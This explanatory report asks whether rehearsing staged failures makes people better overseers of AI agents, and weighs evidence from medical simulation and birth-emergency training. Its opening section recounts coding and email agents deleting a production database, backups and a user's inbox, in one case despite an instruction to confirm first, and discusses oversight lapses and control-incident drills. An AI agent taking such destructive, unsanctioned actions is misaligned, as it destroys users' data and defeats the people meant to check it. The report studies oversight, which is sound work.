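# Does simulated failure training make people better overseers of autonomous agents?

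## The overseer's task and the case for rehearsing failures

An AI agent is a system that uses tools to take a series of actions towards a goal, without a person choosing each step. Agents write and run code, sort email, move files and spend money. An overseer is the person who watches an agent's work and can question, stop, correct or reverse it. Simulated failure training gives overseers practice on staged failures, in which they see an agent go wrong and have to act. Pilots and medical teams have trained this way for decades, and much of the evidence on its effects comes from them.

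### One evening, four tasks

On 26 February 2026 Alexey Grigorev, who runs a platform for online data courses, was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a website to Amazon's cloud service. By about 11 pm the agent had deleted the course platform's live database, which held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. Fortune (2026) covered the episode as one of a growing number of errors in AI-assisted programming. The fullest account, Grigorev's *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, is useful because it records what he saw at each point and how he responded.

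The agent was using Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources and keeps a state file recording which ones exist. Grigorev had changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Without it, Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as absent and began to build everything again. When Grigorev saw a long list of new resources that made no sense to him, he stopped the agent and asked why it was creating them. The agent's answer indicated that the missing state file was the cause. He cancelled the command, which had already created some duplicates, and told the agent to find and delete only those.

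Meanwhile, he fetched the archive containing the old state file and gave it to the agent for comparison. He did not notice the agent unpack it and replace the current state file with the old one, which listed the live course platform. The agent then printed a message that it would stop deleting items one by one and run "terraform destroy", a command that removes everything listed in the state file. Grigorev thought this "looked logical" and let it run.

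The overseer's task has four parts, and the evening tested all of them. *Noticing* is seeing that something is off, as Grigorev did with the list of resources. *Diagnosing* is working out what has gone wrong and what would make it worse. *Intervening* is stopping or redirecting the agent in time. *Recovering* is undoing the damage. In the first half of the evening, Grigorev noticed, diagnosed and intervened within minutes. In the second half, the dangerous command was plainly visible on his screen before it ran, but he was still picturing the situation as it was before one file changed, so the command looked like tidying up.

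Recovery took a day. The deletion had also removed the automatic backups, so he upgraded his Amazon support plan, which adds about 10% to his bill. Amazon's staff then found a copy that he could not see from his account. One of the restored tables held 1,943,200 rows.

Oversight can also fail at other points. In February 2026 Summer Yue watched an agent called OpenClaw delete her email, although she had told it to confirm before acting. She noticed at once but could not stop it from her phone. "I had to RUN to my Mac mini," she wrote in a post that Willison (2026) reproduced. In July 2025 Replit's coding agent deleted a founder's production database, and the founder learned of it only after the deletion was complete. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) include that case among the 695 incidents they drew from two public repositories. They conclude that what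 a person can know, see, stop and undo depends critically on how the agent is set up and how much it does between moments of human involvement.

This limits what training can do. Practice would not have given Yue a stop button on her phone. Grigorev's own remedies were mostly engineering. He removed the agent's permission to execute commands, turned on deletion protection and stored backups where Terraform could not reach them. He also set up a nightly job that restores the latest backup and checks that the copy responds to a query, which is an automated rehearsal of recovery. The case for training is strongest where the overseer had the information and the means to act but still let the failure through, as Grigorev did with his second decision that evening.

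### Why the job itself gives so little practice

People usually get good at handling trouble by handling it. Overseers of agents get few chances to learn this way, and the simplest reason is that serious failures are rare in any one person's working life. Incident records can't show how rare, because they leave out the runs that went well. Wang and colleagues, for example, counted failures that reached the press or a repository. If, for illustration, one run in a thousand failed badly and a person oversaw five runs a day, that person would meet a serious failure about once in 200 working days, and the next one might have a different cause.

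The other reason comes from "Ironies of Automation" (1983), in which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation wears away the abilities it still requires of people. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply her argument to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. The more an automated system can do, the less its operator practises the work and the less the operator knows about what the system is currently doing. The operator is therefore least prepared when the system fails and a person has to step in. A more reliable agent leaves its overseer with less practice, so the need for practice away from the job grows as the agent improves.

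Overseers get some practice from correcting the small mistakes that agents often make, but they mostly practise approving. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who answer one permission request after another stop paying attention to what they approve. They also cite work on experienced developers who trusted an agent's stated plan to match what it would do, and who assumed that code was correct because it passed its automated tests. Two terms from research on automation cover most of this behaviour. *Complacency* means checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. *Automation bias* means following its wrong advice, or failing to act because it gave no warning. Wang and colleagues found similar incidents, in which supervision lapsed while the agent was still performing as expected.

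Mitchell and colleagues are arguing a position, and they call the evidence that agents in particular have this effect "emerging". Some of that evidence is programmers' self-reports. The general mechanism is well established in human factors research, the study of how people work with machines, but the size of the effect among people who oversee coding agents is still uncertain.

Bainbridge also argues that overseers lose both skill and awareness of the system's present state. Practice is an obvious remedy for the loss of skill, but simulation can't teach an overseer which state file is on their laptop. At most, it could build a habit of checking before a destructive command runs. Grigorev's case was almost entirely a loss of awareness. He had the skill, as he explained in Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, where he said that he teaches Terraform and knows it well enough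 to feel comfortable.

So the argument shows that overseers lack experience with failures, but we need evidence about training to know whether staged failures can make up for that.

### Who now asks for training

Official bodies have begun to call for such rehearsals anyway. In October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, National Security Agency and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for managing incidents with advanced agents. Practice 2.2 begins, "Run drills and simulations to prepare for SI control incidents", and extends the drills to detection, response, recovery and reporting. "SI" stands for super intelligence, but the document defines an SI agent broadly, as a system that can take in information and act on its own in service of a specified goal.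 A control incident occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach the limits its operator set. The agencies also define near-misses as events that fell short of an incident but carried a foreseeable risk of one.

The practice is described in a single sentence, which gives no details of what the drills should contain or how often to run them. It is also aimed mainly at a narrow group of organisations, those that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with limited supervision. The agencies add that the practices may apply to those who deploy such agents.

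The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, requires competent human oversight of "high-risk" systems but does not specifically require drills. Deployers, the organisations that use these systems, must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and support them, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. The abilities listed on the Commission's *Article 14* page are close to the four tasks above. Overseers must be able to deal with anomalies, interpret the system's output correctly, override or reverse it, and halt the system with a stop button or similar means. They must also remain aware of automation bias, though awareness does not ensure that they will resist it.

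Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, moving the start to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that fall under the safety laws in Annex I. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline gives the same dates and lists late technical standards as one reason for the delay. The high-risk uses in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or credit, or protects critical infrastructure. Using a coding agent on a course website would not ordinarily count as high-risk.

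Article 4 of the Act, on AI literacy, covers everyone else, but the July amendment softened it. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A company could plausibly meet this requirement with a slide presentation. Organisations that want to do more need to know what works before they decide what to buy or build.

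### From the exercise to the job

*Transfer* is the effect of training on performance in the real task rather than in the simulator. Employers pay for transfer, but it is much harder to observe than a test score at the end of a course. Researchers in medical education therefore sort their evidence into ranked levels, similar to a scheme for judging training that the American researcher Donald Kirkpatrick popularized.

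| Rung | What researchers measure | What it would be for an overseer of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Whether trainees liked the course and feel more confident | Ratings on a form after the exercise |
| Learning in the simulator | Performance on staged cases | Share of staged failures that the trainee stops |
| Behaviour at work | What people do in the real task | Whether the overseer checks before approving a destructive command |
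| Outcomes | Results for those whom the work serves | Data lost, hours of outage, money misspent |

*Evaluating the Impact of Simulation on Translational Patient Outcomes* (McGaghie, Draycott and colleagues, 2018) labels the upper three rungs T1 (results in the educational laboratory), T2 (better patient care) and T3 (better health). The paper reviewed research on medical simulation and found gains at all three levels from programmes that were thematic, sustained and cumulative. Because the review was a qualitative synthesis, it supports the claim that transfer happens under good conditions but does not estimate how likely a randomly chosen course is to achieve it.

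A gain on one rung does not guarantee a gain on the next. Suppose a company turns Grigorev's accident into an exercise. The engineers enjoy it and come out feeling confident. On a second attempt, nearly all of them inspect the state file before allowing the destroy command, so they have learned something in the simulator. A month later, an agent that has been right all week asks permission to run the same command. It is the fortieth request of the afternoon, and nobody has told the engineers to expect a failure. They approve it without inspecting the state file, so their behaviour at work has not changed. Or suppose they do inspect the file every time, but the next accident comes from an access key with too many permissions. Their behaviour has improved without reducing the losses.

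The exercise is invented, but people do sometimes fail to apply what they know. Grigorev, for example, would presumably have scored very well on any written test about Terraform.

### What would count as a better overseer

An overseer who stops every run catches every failure but makes the agent useless. Any measure of oversight therefore has to count both *hits* (interventions on failing runs) and *false alarms* (interventions on sound runs).

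These counts depend on two properties of the person. *Discrimination* is the ability to tell failing runs from sound ones, regardless of how suspicious the person generally is. The *response threshold* is how much evidence of trouble the person needs before intervening. Two people can have the same discrimination but different thresholds, in which case the one with the lower threshold intervenes on weaker evidence and has more hits and more false alarms.

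Suppose a group of overseers monitors 1,000 runs, ten of which are failing. Before training, the group stops four of the failing runs and 20 of the 990 sound ones. After one course, it stops eight failing runs and 25 sound ones. After a different course, it would also stop eight failing runs, but along with about 170 sound ones. The two courses look equally effective if we count only the failing runs stopped. By the standard calculation, though, the second course has made the overseers more willing to stop runs without making them better at telling good runs from bad. Training with simulated failures carries this risk because a trainee who has spent a day watching agents go wrong may just come away more suspicious.

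If a false alarm wastes two minutes and a missed failure destroys a database, it makes sense for overseers to be more suspicious of irreversible commands, but a manager could achieve that with a written rule and no simulator. The stronger claim for training is that it improves discrimination, so a better overseer here means one who catches more failures without stopping much more sound work.

Even this standard requires care in deciding where to stop counting. When Grigorev cancelled the first command, he scored a hit by any definition, because the run was failing and he halted it. But the command had left duplicates behind, and the database was lost while they were being cleared up.

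## Medical simulation: pooled trials, realism and learning from error

Doctors face a version of the overseer's problem. They have to notice that a patient is getting dangerously worse, work out why and act in time. *Simulation Training to Improve the Ability of First-Year Doctors* (Buist and Webster, 2019) cites a study in which first-year doctors had typically dealt with only one or two such patients before they graduated. Medical schools and hospitals simulate these emergencies, along with many routine procedures, and researchers have measured the results at every level from trainees' satisfaction to patients' outcomes.

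### From the simulator to the patient

*Technology-Enhanced Simulation for Health Professions Education* (Cook, Hatala and colleagues, 2011) pooled 609 studies of 35,226 trainees who had learned on mannequins, plastic models, virtual-reality systems, animals or cadavers. Of these studies, 158 covered minimally invasive surgery, 87 covered resuscitation and trauma, and 33 covered communication and team skills. Much of this evidence therefore concerns manual skill, and only part concerns judgement in an emergency, which is closer to what an overseer of agents does.

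The studies used different tests, so the researchers converted each result into a standardised effect size. This is the trained group's average minus the comparison group's average, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. For example, if untrained doctors average 60 points on a checklist, with a standard deviation of 10, and trained doctors average 68, the effect size is 0.8. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average trained doctor outscores 79% of the untrained ones. By convention, an effect above 0.8 is large and one between 0.5 and 0.8 is moderate.

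| What researchers measured | Studies | Pooled effect (95% confidence interval) | Effect in randomised trials only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, usually on a written test | 118 | 1.20 (1.04 to 1.35) | 0.63 |
| Quality of performance in a test setting | 426 | 1.09 (1.03 to 1.16) | 0.98 |
| Behaviour with real patients | 50 | 0.81 (0.66 to 0.96) | 0.85 |
| Effects on patients | 32 | 0.50 (0.34 to 0.66) | 0.37 |

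The effect gets smaller as the measurement moves away from the simulator, but that doesn't mean that half of the learning is lost before trainees treat patients. The rows come from different studies of different skills, so no single group of trainees was measured at every stage. Each effect is also divided by the spread of the results, which changes between rows. Patients' results vary for many reasons unrelated to the doctor, such as age and illness, and dividing by this wider spread makes the same real improvement look smaller.

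The top two rows deserve the most suspicion. Two-thirds of the 609 studies tested a single group before and after the course, so some of the gain may come from ordinary work or from taking the test twice. In the randomised trials, the effect on knowledge is about half as large. The effect on performance shrinks less, but most trainees were tested on the simulator they had trained on, and only 14% of these measures used a different kind of simulator. The effect on behaviour with patients is more reassuring, because it is no smaller in the 30 randomised trials than in the full set.

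All four averages hide large differences between courses. In every main analysis by Cook and colleagues, I², the share of the variation between studies that goes beyond what chance would produce, exceeded 50%. Effects on patients ranged from −0.28, slightly worse than no training, to 1.68. The researchers looked for an explanation in features such as feedback and the spacing of practice, but mostly didn't find one. So although 0.50 fairly summarizes past courses, it doesn't reliably predict how well a new one will work.

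### Compared with what?

Every figure in the table compares simulation with no training, or with the same trainees' scores before the simulation. Almost any teaching on a topic beats none, so an employer choosing between a simulator and a two-hour seminar needs a direct comparison of the two.

Members of the same research team later looked only at patient outcomes, in 50 studies with at least 3,221 trainees and 16,742 patients. The pooled effect of simulation compared with no training was 0.47 (confidence interval 0.31 to 0.63). In nine comparisons with another kind of teaching, it was 0.36 (−0.06 to 0.78). This estimate is only a little lower, but its wide interval is consistent with anything from no benefit to a nearly large one. Patients may have benefited from simulation in particular or just from having better-taught doctors.

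Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because only 14 of the 50 studies used an appropriate unit of analysis. The usual mistake is to train doctors but analyse their patients as if each were an independent result. If 20 doctors treat ten patients each, the researchers have 200 results, but the results for each doctor's patients all depend on that doctor's skill. To correct for this, statisticians divide the number of patients by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients per doctor and ρ is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between doctors. With ten patients each and a ρ of 0.2, the 200 patients carry about as much information as 71 independent ones. Ignoring this may barely change the average effect, but it makes the effect look more certain than it is. A trial in which ten overseers each watched 1,000 agent runs would have the same problem, because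 its 10,000 results would come from only ten people.

*Technology-enhanced simulation for healthcare professionals* (2023), a newer meta-analysis, provides firmer evidence on skills. It covers 59 randomised trials that compared simulation with traditional teaching on the same topic and then tested everyone outside the simulator. The tests ranged from written exams to procedures on animal models and the care of real patients. The pooled effect was 0.80, with an interval from 0.60 to 1.00. Trainees took the tests immediately after the teaching, so the result is weak evidence of what they could still do a month later. The effect is also much less certain for physicians already in practice, who are closer than medical students to most people who oversee coding agents. The estimate for these physicians was 0.64, with an interval from −0.16 to 1.44.

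### Emergencies on the ward

Caring for a patient who may be deteriorating is probably the medical task most like overseeing an agent, since the doctor has to interpret incomplete signs and decide whether to step in. Buist and Webster found 48 studies of simulations that prepared new doctors for this task. Half measured only what the trainees thought of the course, and 22 measured knowledge or performance in a simulator. Two measured behaviour in the workplace, and none measured patient outcomes.

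Trained participants performed 16% better in simulated scenarios and 7% better in written tests. The larger gain may partly reflect familiarity with the equipment. In 12 of the 13 studies that used a simulator for both teaching and testing, the comparison group had no simulator training and first used the mannequin in the exam. Some trainees reported needing time to get used to it. Both workplace studies favoured simulation. In the stronger one, researchers randomly assigned first-year doctors to four extra hours of simulation and then graded them as they assessed a real patient. The other relied on the opinions of nurses and teaching staff, who compared the trained group with the previous year's intake.

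Reviewers who include only studies that measure patient outcomes find few. Zanin, Poletto and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the impact of simulation on patient outcomes*, found only 16 in intensive care for children and newborns, including studies of maternity training in Scotland and brief weekly resuscitation practice in Tanzania. Three were randomised trials, and the reviewers judged the risk of bias to be serious or critical in the other 13.

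Studies at a single hospital tended to report better results than those across several. At one hospital in Michigan, staff held mock cardiac arrests at random times and debriefed immediately afterwards, and survival after real arrests rose to about 50% within a year. In California, a 12-month programme of newborn resuscitation exercises at several hospitals made no significant difference to survival without chronic lung disease among 2,626 very small infants. Zanin and colleagues suggest that a single hospital can fit the training to its own needs and culture, while a large programme has to rely on trainers of uneven quality. They also raise the possibility that the single-hospital results are inflated, because before-and-after studies include the effects of every other improvement a hospital makes in the same period, and successful programmes are more likely to be published. Under either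 explanation, a company that buys an exercise developed elsewhere should expect less benefit than its developers reported.

Other reviews from 2026 show the same imbalance. *Effectiveness and implementation of simulation training in obstetric and gynecological surgery education* (2026) pools 30 randomised trials and finds an effect of 0.82 on surgical skill, but only three of the trials reported anything about patients. *Progress in educational theory and translational implementation of simulation-based education* (2026) describes the evidence on deaths and major complications as "methodologically limited", with small samples, single sites and short follow-up.

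### A trial in the operating theatre

One small trial avoids several of these problems. During heart surgery, a heart-lung machine pumps and oxygenates the patient's blood. At the end, the team weans the patient off the machine, reducing its support as the heart takes over again. The anaesthetist watches blood pressure and other signs, works out the cause of any weakness and treats it.

Bruppacher and colleagues (2010), in *Simulation-based training improves physicians' performance in patient care*, recruited 20 senior anaesthesia trainees with little experience of weaning patients from cardiopulmonary bypass, and 60 patients scheduled for elective coronary bypass surgery. Every trainee studied the same written material and weaned one patient as a baseline test. The researchers then randomly assigned each trainee to two hours in either a high-fidelity simulator or an interactive seminar.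 The trainees weaned a second patient within two weeks and a third five weeks after the training.

The two groups performed similarly at baseline, but the simulation group did better on both later occasions. At five weeks, it completed 93.2% of checklist actions, compared with 77.0% for the seminar group, and was rated higher on non-technical skills such as decision-making.

The seminar group had the same amount of teaching, and the test took place on real patients, so neither extra teaching nor familiarity with a simulator can explain the gap. This is good evidence that the simulator training carried over to behaviour at work, though it comes from only 20 people. The trial did not establish that the patients recovered better. The event it tested was also scheduled, so each trainee knew when the weaning would begin and that it might go wrong, whereas an overseer seldom knows which of the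 day's runs will fail.

### How realistic the simulator has to be

Lifelike medical simulators have taught little more than simpler ones in direct comparisons, although buyers tend to assume that more realism means more learning. The lifelike ones can cost close to six figures. *The minimal relationship between simulation fidelity and transfer of learning* (Norman, Dore and Grierson, 2012) reviewed 24 studies that compared high-fidelity with low-fidelity simulators for listening to the heart and lungs, for surgical techniques and for complex tasks such as cardiac resuscitation. Training on either kind produced better results than no training. High-fidelity simulators had an average advantage of 1% to 2% over low-fidelity ones, and nearly all the studies found no significant difference between the two.

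A later randomised trial, *Effect of training using high-versus low-fidelity simulator mannequins on neonatal intubation skills* (2022), found the same for placing a breathing tube in a newborn, both immediately after training and six to nine months later. The trial had 28 trainees and could easily have missed a moderate difference, so the consistent results of the 24 earlier studies are stronger evidence.

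Expensive equipment may not feel realistic. In one study that Buist and Webster reviewed, only 26% of learners rated a high-fidelity mannequin as realistic. In another, 89% rated a simulation as realistic when it used a human actor, who can answer questions about pain.

Part of the trouble is that *fidelity* can mean either physical resemblance or that the simulation demands the same decisions and actions as the real task. Cook and colleagues had planned to record the fidelity of every simulator in their review but gave up because they could not define it in a way that raters applied consistently. *Reconsidering fidelity in simulation-based training* (Hamstra, Brydges and colleagues, 2014), which several of the same researchers co-wrote, recommends replacing the term with "physical resemblance" and "functional task alignment", and urges designers to concentrate on the second.

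A training copy of a coding agent's screen that marked the changed state file in red would look realistic, but it would remove the decision Grigorev got wrong, which was whether to open the file before approving a command. A plain text log would preserve that decision if trainees had to make it themselves, even though the log would look nothing like his screen.

A cheap plastic model that works well in a trial has probably kept the features that matter for the skill, so the comparisons don't prove that every crude simulation would work. A designer who removes the wrong feature may end up teaching a different task. For a new kind of task, such as overseeing agents, nobody can yet be sure which features matter.

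### Debriefing

A staged emergency usually ends with a *debriefing*, a structured discussion of the exercise. The group first reconstructs events from a recording or log. Each person then explains what they knew and expected at key moments, and a facilitator helps them work out why a wrong action seemed right. Finally, they agree on what they would do differently. In Grigorev's case, the group would focus on what he believed when he let the destroy command run, and he could use the log to find when that belief stopped being true.

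Issenberg, McGaghie and colleagues (2005), in *Features and uses of high-fidelity medical simulations that lead to effective learning*, reviewed 109 studies, 47% of which reported feedback as the most important feature of simulation training, ahead of repeated practice at 39%. In the courses that Buist and Webster reviewed, feedback lasted 21 minutes on average, about as long as the simulation.

Unlike a count of what researchers consider important, Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's meta-analysis, *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (2013), measures the effect of debriefing. Across studies inside and outside medicine, it found that people who debriefed did better afterwards than those who did not.

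Cook and colleagues found, contrary to their expectations, that courses with a lot of feedback often had smaller effects. This is weak evidence against feedback, because the courses also differed in many other ways and the raters agreed only moderately on how much feedback each course contained.

When instructors step in may also matter. *Technology-enhanced simulation for healthcare professionals* reports an effect of 1.13 where nobody instructed the trainees during the simulation and 0.60 where somebody did. This again compares different trials, but the gap may arise because instructors who step in early prevent mistakes that trainees would have learned from.

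### Training that invites errors

*Error management training* takes that idea further. Learners attempt difficult problems before the instructor explains the solution. The instructor tells them to expect errors and to use them to work out what they have misunderstood. In the usual alternative, error avoidance training, learners see the correct method first and try not to deviate from it.

In much of the early research, participants learned to use software. Keith and Frese's meta-analysis, *Effectiveness of Error Management Training* (2008), found that the training helped overall, and helped more on tasks that differed from the training than on tasks that resembled it. That is promising for overseers, because the next failure they face may have a different cause from the last.

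Dyre and colleagues tested error management training on real patients in *Imperfect practice makes perfect* (2017). Sixty medical students learned to estimate foetal weight on an ultrasound simulator, with either error management or error avoidance training, and then scanned pregnant women. The error management group scored 67.7% on a scale of scanning skill, against 51.7% for the other group. Their weight estimates were off by 16.7% on average, compared with 26.6%, but that difference was not statistically significant.

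Instructors may need to do more than tell people that mistakes are welcome. Schmidt, Schauwinhold and colleagues (2024), in *Safety management within the scope of teaching practical clinical skills*, tested roughly this approach with 430 first-year students of medicine and related subjects who were learning resuscitation. All took the same course. One group also saw a video and posters that presented errors as part of learning, a second saw a version that told them to avoid errors, and a third saw neither.

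A week later, 63.8% of the group told that errors were welcome pressed the chest to the correct depth, against about 40% in each of the other two groups. But most of that lead existed before the training, when 46.4% of the group got the depth right, against 27.2% in the error avoidance group and 34.5% in the third. The groups did equally well on compression speed. The researchers also assigned students to the three conditions in groups of 12 but calculated their intervals as if each student were independent, which is the unit-of-analysis error again. They set out to show that welcoming errors does no harm, and the results support that better than they support a benefit.

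In *Error Management Training and Adaptive Expertise in Learning Computed Tomography Interpretation*, Aliaga, Bavolek and colleagues (2024) varied how many errors trainees made. They randomly assigned 212 emergency medicine trainees to three versions of a one-hour online course on reading head CT scans, all with the same nine cases and explanations. One group had to answer hard questions before reading each explanation, such as what type of bleeding the scan showed and where it was. Another answered easy questions, such as whether there was any bleeding. The third only read the explanations.

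| Group | Errors during training | Score on familiar cases | Score on new kinds of case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard questions first | 51.4% | 75.1% | 60.6% |
| Easy questions first | 15.8% | 73.6% | 45.2% |
| Explanations only | No questions | 74.4% | 40.9% |

On cases like those in the course, the three groups did equally well. On unfamiliar cases, the trainees who had struggled scored about 15 points higher than those who had answered easy questions, who did not do significantly better than those who had only read. An evaluation that used only familiar cases would have missed the benefit. A company could miss it too if it tested its overseers only on the accident it had taught them.

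Aliaga and colleagues attribute 87% of the difference between the two question groups to the number of errors made in training. The design doesn't fully support this, because the hard questions also made people look more closely at each scan, which may teach something even when they answer correctly. Only 150 of the 212 trainees finished the test, and the hard-question group had the lowest completion rate, 64%. If weaker trainees in that group dropped out more often, its average would be too high, although those who finished and those who dropped out had similar backgrounds. The trainees also took the test straight after the course, and they knew they were looking for something wrong, which overseers usually don't know.

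## Birth emergencies in Bristol and Scotland

Few kinds of simulation training have both a success and a failure documented in as much detail as training for birth emergencies. In 2000, staff at a maternity ward in Bristol began practising for a rare complication of birth, and over the next 12 years far fewer babies there suffered the nerve damage it can cause. A randomised trial later tested the Bristol course in 12 Scottish maternity units and found no benefit on a broader measure of babies' health.

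### A trapped shoulder

In shoulder dystocia, the baby's head comes out but a shoulder catches behind the mother's pubic bone, and the baby may run short of oxygen. The obvious response, pulling on the head while the shoulders are stuck, stretches and sometimes damages the brachial plexus, the nerves that move the arm (Crofts, Lenguerrand and colleagues, *Prevention of Brachial Plexus Injury*, 2016). Eke, an obstetrician at Johns Hopkins University, reports that 80% to 96% of these injuries heal within three months; the rest are permanent.

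Staff can free the shoulder with a few recognised manoeuvres: bending the mother's legs back, pressing just above her pubic bone, turning the baby's shoulders from inside, or delivering the arm nearest her back first. They have to do this within minutes, usually with little experience of it. In the largest studies cited in the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists' *Shoulder Dystocia* guideline, the complication occurred in 0.58% to 0.70% of vaginal births, and doctors cannot reliably predict it. For *Ten years of simulation-based shoulder dystocia training* (2018), Dahlberg, Nelson and colleagues surveyed trained staff at a maternity unit in Linköping, Sweden, three times. Each time, between 32% and 39% said they had never encountered a case at work.

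Like midwives, overseers of agents face a rare failure in which the natural reaction can make things worse. But shoulder dystocia is usually easy to notice, because the baby's head is out and the body does not follow, so the training mostly tests how well midwives intervene. Grigorev lost his database because he did not notice that anything was wrong, and the training is weak evidence about that kind of mistake.

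### Twelve years at Southmead

Southmead Hospital in Bristol handles about 6,000 births a year. Its one-day course brings midwives, doctors and other maternity staff together to practise handling several emergencies, including severe bleeding and seizures. The course includes a 30-minute practical session on shoulder dystocia. Staff had to attend every year. The hospital's team later published the course for others as PROMPT, short for Practical Obstetric Multi-Professional Training.

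Crofts and colleagues compared three four-year periods.

| | 1996–99 (before the course) | 2001–04 | 2009–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded cases of shoulder dystocia | 324 | 262 | 562 |
| Cases in which staff used a recognised manoeuvre | 46.3% | 92% | 99.8% |
| Babies with a nerve injury at birth | 24 (7.4%) | 6 (2.3%) | 7 (1.3%) |
| Nerve injuries per 1,000 vaginal births | 1.51 | 0.46 | 0.41 |

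In the last period, no injury lasted more than 12 months.

Before the course, the notes for more than half of the cases recorded no recognised manoeuvre, so the training had a lot of room to help. Trainees also improved in the simulator. *Practical obstetric multi-professional training (PROMPT)* (Papageorgiou, Brodowski and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which 42.9% of trainees could deliver the mannequin's baby before training and 83.3% could afterwards. Together, these studies show gains in the simulator, in behaviour at work and in patients' outcomes, which is rare for simulation training.

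### What a time series can rule out

The Southmead study is an *interrupted time series*, a design in which researchers measure an outcome repeatedly in one place and check whether it changes when something new begins. With many measurements from beforehand, they can extend the earlier trend and compare later results with it. This guards against mistaking one bad year, or an improvement already under way, for an effect of the training.

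Southmead's results stayed good in two periods several years apart, so they are unlikely to be a brief run of luck. But the comparison uses a single average for the years before the course, which can't show whether injuries were already falling. The design also can't separate the effect of the course from that of other changes at the hospital. Pong and Bressler (2015), in *Improved shoulder dystocia management and outcomes after training*, point out that the caesarean rate rose after the training began. A caesarean avoids most of the danger, so if doctors increasingly chose one for the largest babies, some of the hardest cases would have disappeared from the figures.

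Better recording could also lower the injury percentage without preventing any injuries. The percentage is the share of recorded cases in which the baby was injured. Trained staff may recognise and record mild cases that they would once have resolved without writing them down. Mild cases rarely injure the baby, so including them lowers the percentage. Recorded cases did become more common at Southmead, rising from about 2% of vaginal births in the first two periods to 3.3% in the third, according to Papageorgiou and colleagues.

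The table's last row avoids this problem by dividing by all vaginal births. Pong and Bressler report the first and last of those rates, and the middle one is calculated from the 13,117 vaginal births that Papageorgiou and colleagues list for 2001–04. At the rate before the course, the 17,073 vaginal births of 2009–12 would have produced about 26 injuries, but there were seven, so better recording can't explain the main fall. It does explain most of the apparent improvement between the second and third periods, when the percentage nearly halved but the rate per birth hardly changed. The ward seems to have made almost all its progress in the first few years and then kept it.

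The figures on manoeuvres are harder to check because the researchers had to count any manoeuvre missing from the notes as unused. A course that teaches manoeuvres may also improve note-taking, so some of the rise from 46.3% to 99.8% could come from more complete notes.

Linköping's results show how misleading the percentage can be. The hospital began regular team simulations in 2008, and the share of shoulder dystocia cases with a nerve injury fell from 73% (eight of 11) to 40% (eight of 20) and then to 17% (five of 29), with roughly 11,000 deliveries in each period. In the first four years of training, the percentage nearly halved while the number of injured babies stayed the same. Similarly, if a company taught its overseers to report more incidents, the average damage per incident could fall even if the total damage did not.

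### Helsinki and smaller replications

A larger study from Finland, *Impact of simulation training on the management of shoulder dystocia* (Kaijomaa, Gissler and colleagues, 2022), examined about 113,000 deliveries at Helsinki University Women's Hospital between 2010 and 2019. In 2015, the hospital introduced weekly three-hour team sessions, which Eke describes as compulsory for all staff, with priority for the least experienced. The researchers counted permanent injuries, meaning the child still had weakness or limited movement in the arm at age one. This is a more reliable outcome because it doesn't depend on whether anyone at the birth recorded a shoulder dystocia.

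Among recorded cases of shoulder dystocia, the share with a permanent injury fell from 43.5% to 6.0%. But recorded cases rose from 0.1% to 0.3% of deliveries, according to MDedge's *Simulation training on management of shoulder dystocia reduces incidence of permanent BPBI* (2022), so the fall in that share much overstates the improvement, the same problem as in Linköping. Measured against all deliveries, permanent injuries fell from 0.05% to 0.02%, and the number of affected children fell by 55%, which is still a large improvement.

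It also happened while diabetes in pregnancy, induced labour and vacuum deliveries were becoming more common, all of which raise the risk. Staff delivered the baby's rear arm successfully in 23.4% of cases, up from 11.3%, which is one plausible way the training helped. Helsinki had no untrained comparison group, though, so other changes in care over the decade could have contributed.

Smaller studies mostly had similar results, but they provide weak evidence. *Effects of shoulder dystocia training on the incidence of brachial plexus injury* reported that the injury share fell from 30% to 10.7%. Babies were also lighter after the training, but the association remained after the researchers adjusted for such differences. At Hannover Medical School in Germany, which adopted PROMPT in 2017, nerve injuries fell from seven in 48 cases to one in 23, which could easily be due to chance.

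*Impact of Structured Shoulder Dystocia Training on Rates of Neonatal Injuries* (Saylor, Dria and colleagues, 2026) reports that injuries at a Texas hospital fell from 0.45% to 0.18% of deliveries, a change that was also not statistically significant. The hospital started the training because staff were worried about a rise in injuries the year before. After an unusually bad year, injuries often fall regardless of what a hospital does.

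### Twelve units in Scotland

The Scottish trial, called THISTLE, tested whether PROMPT worked outside the hospitals keenest to adopt it. Its organisers thought the earlier results too promising to deny any unit the course, so they used a *stepped-wedge* design, in which every unit eventually gets the training but the starting dates are assigned at random. THISTLE divided 12 maternity units into three groups of four, with starting dates six months apart.

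| Planned schedule | Oct 2013–Mar 2014 | Apr–Sep 2014 | Oct 2014–Mar 2015 | Apr 2015–Sep 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First four units | Untrained | Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Second four units | Untrained | Untrained | Trained | Trained |
| Last four units | Untrained | Untrained | Untrained | Trained |

The useful comparisons are within the middle two columns, where trained and untrained units are delivering babies in the same months. If results across Scotland are improving or worsening for some other reason, that should affect both groups, and the analysis can subtract the trend. Southmead was a single hospital, so it had no such comparison.

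Each unit sent two midwives, an obstetrician and an anaesthetist on a two-day course for trainers. They went home with manuals, checklists and videos, and were supposed to train all their colleagues within a year. The researchers then counted full-term babies with a low Apgar score (below 7) five minutes after birth. The score rates a newborn's condition from 0 to 10, based on signs such as breathing and heart rate. THISTLE excluded planned caesareans.

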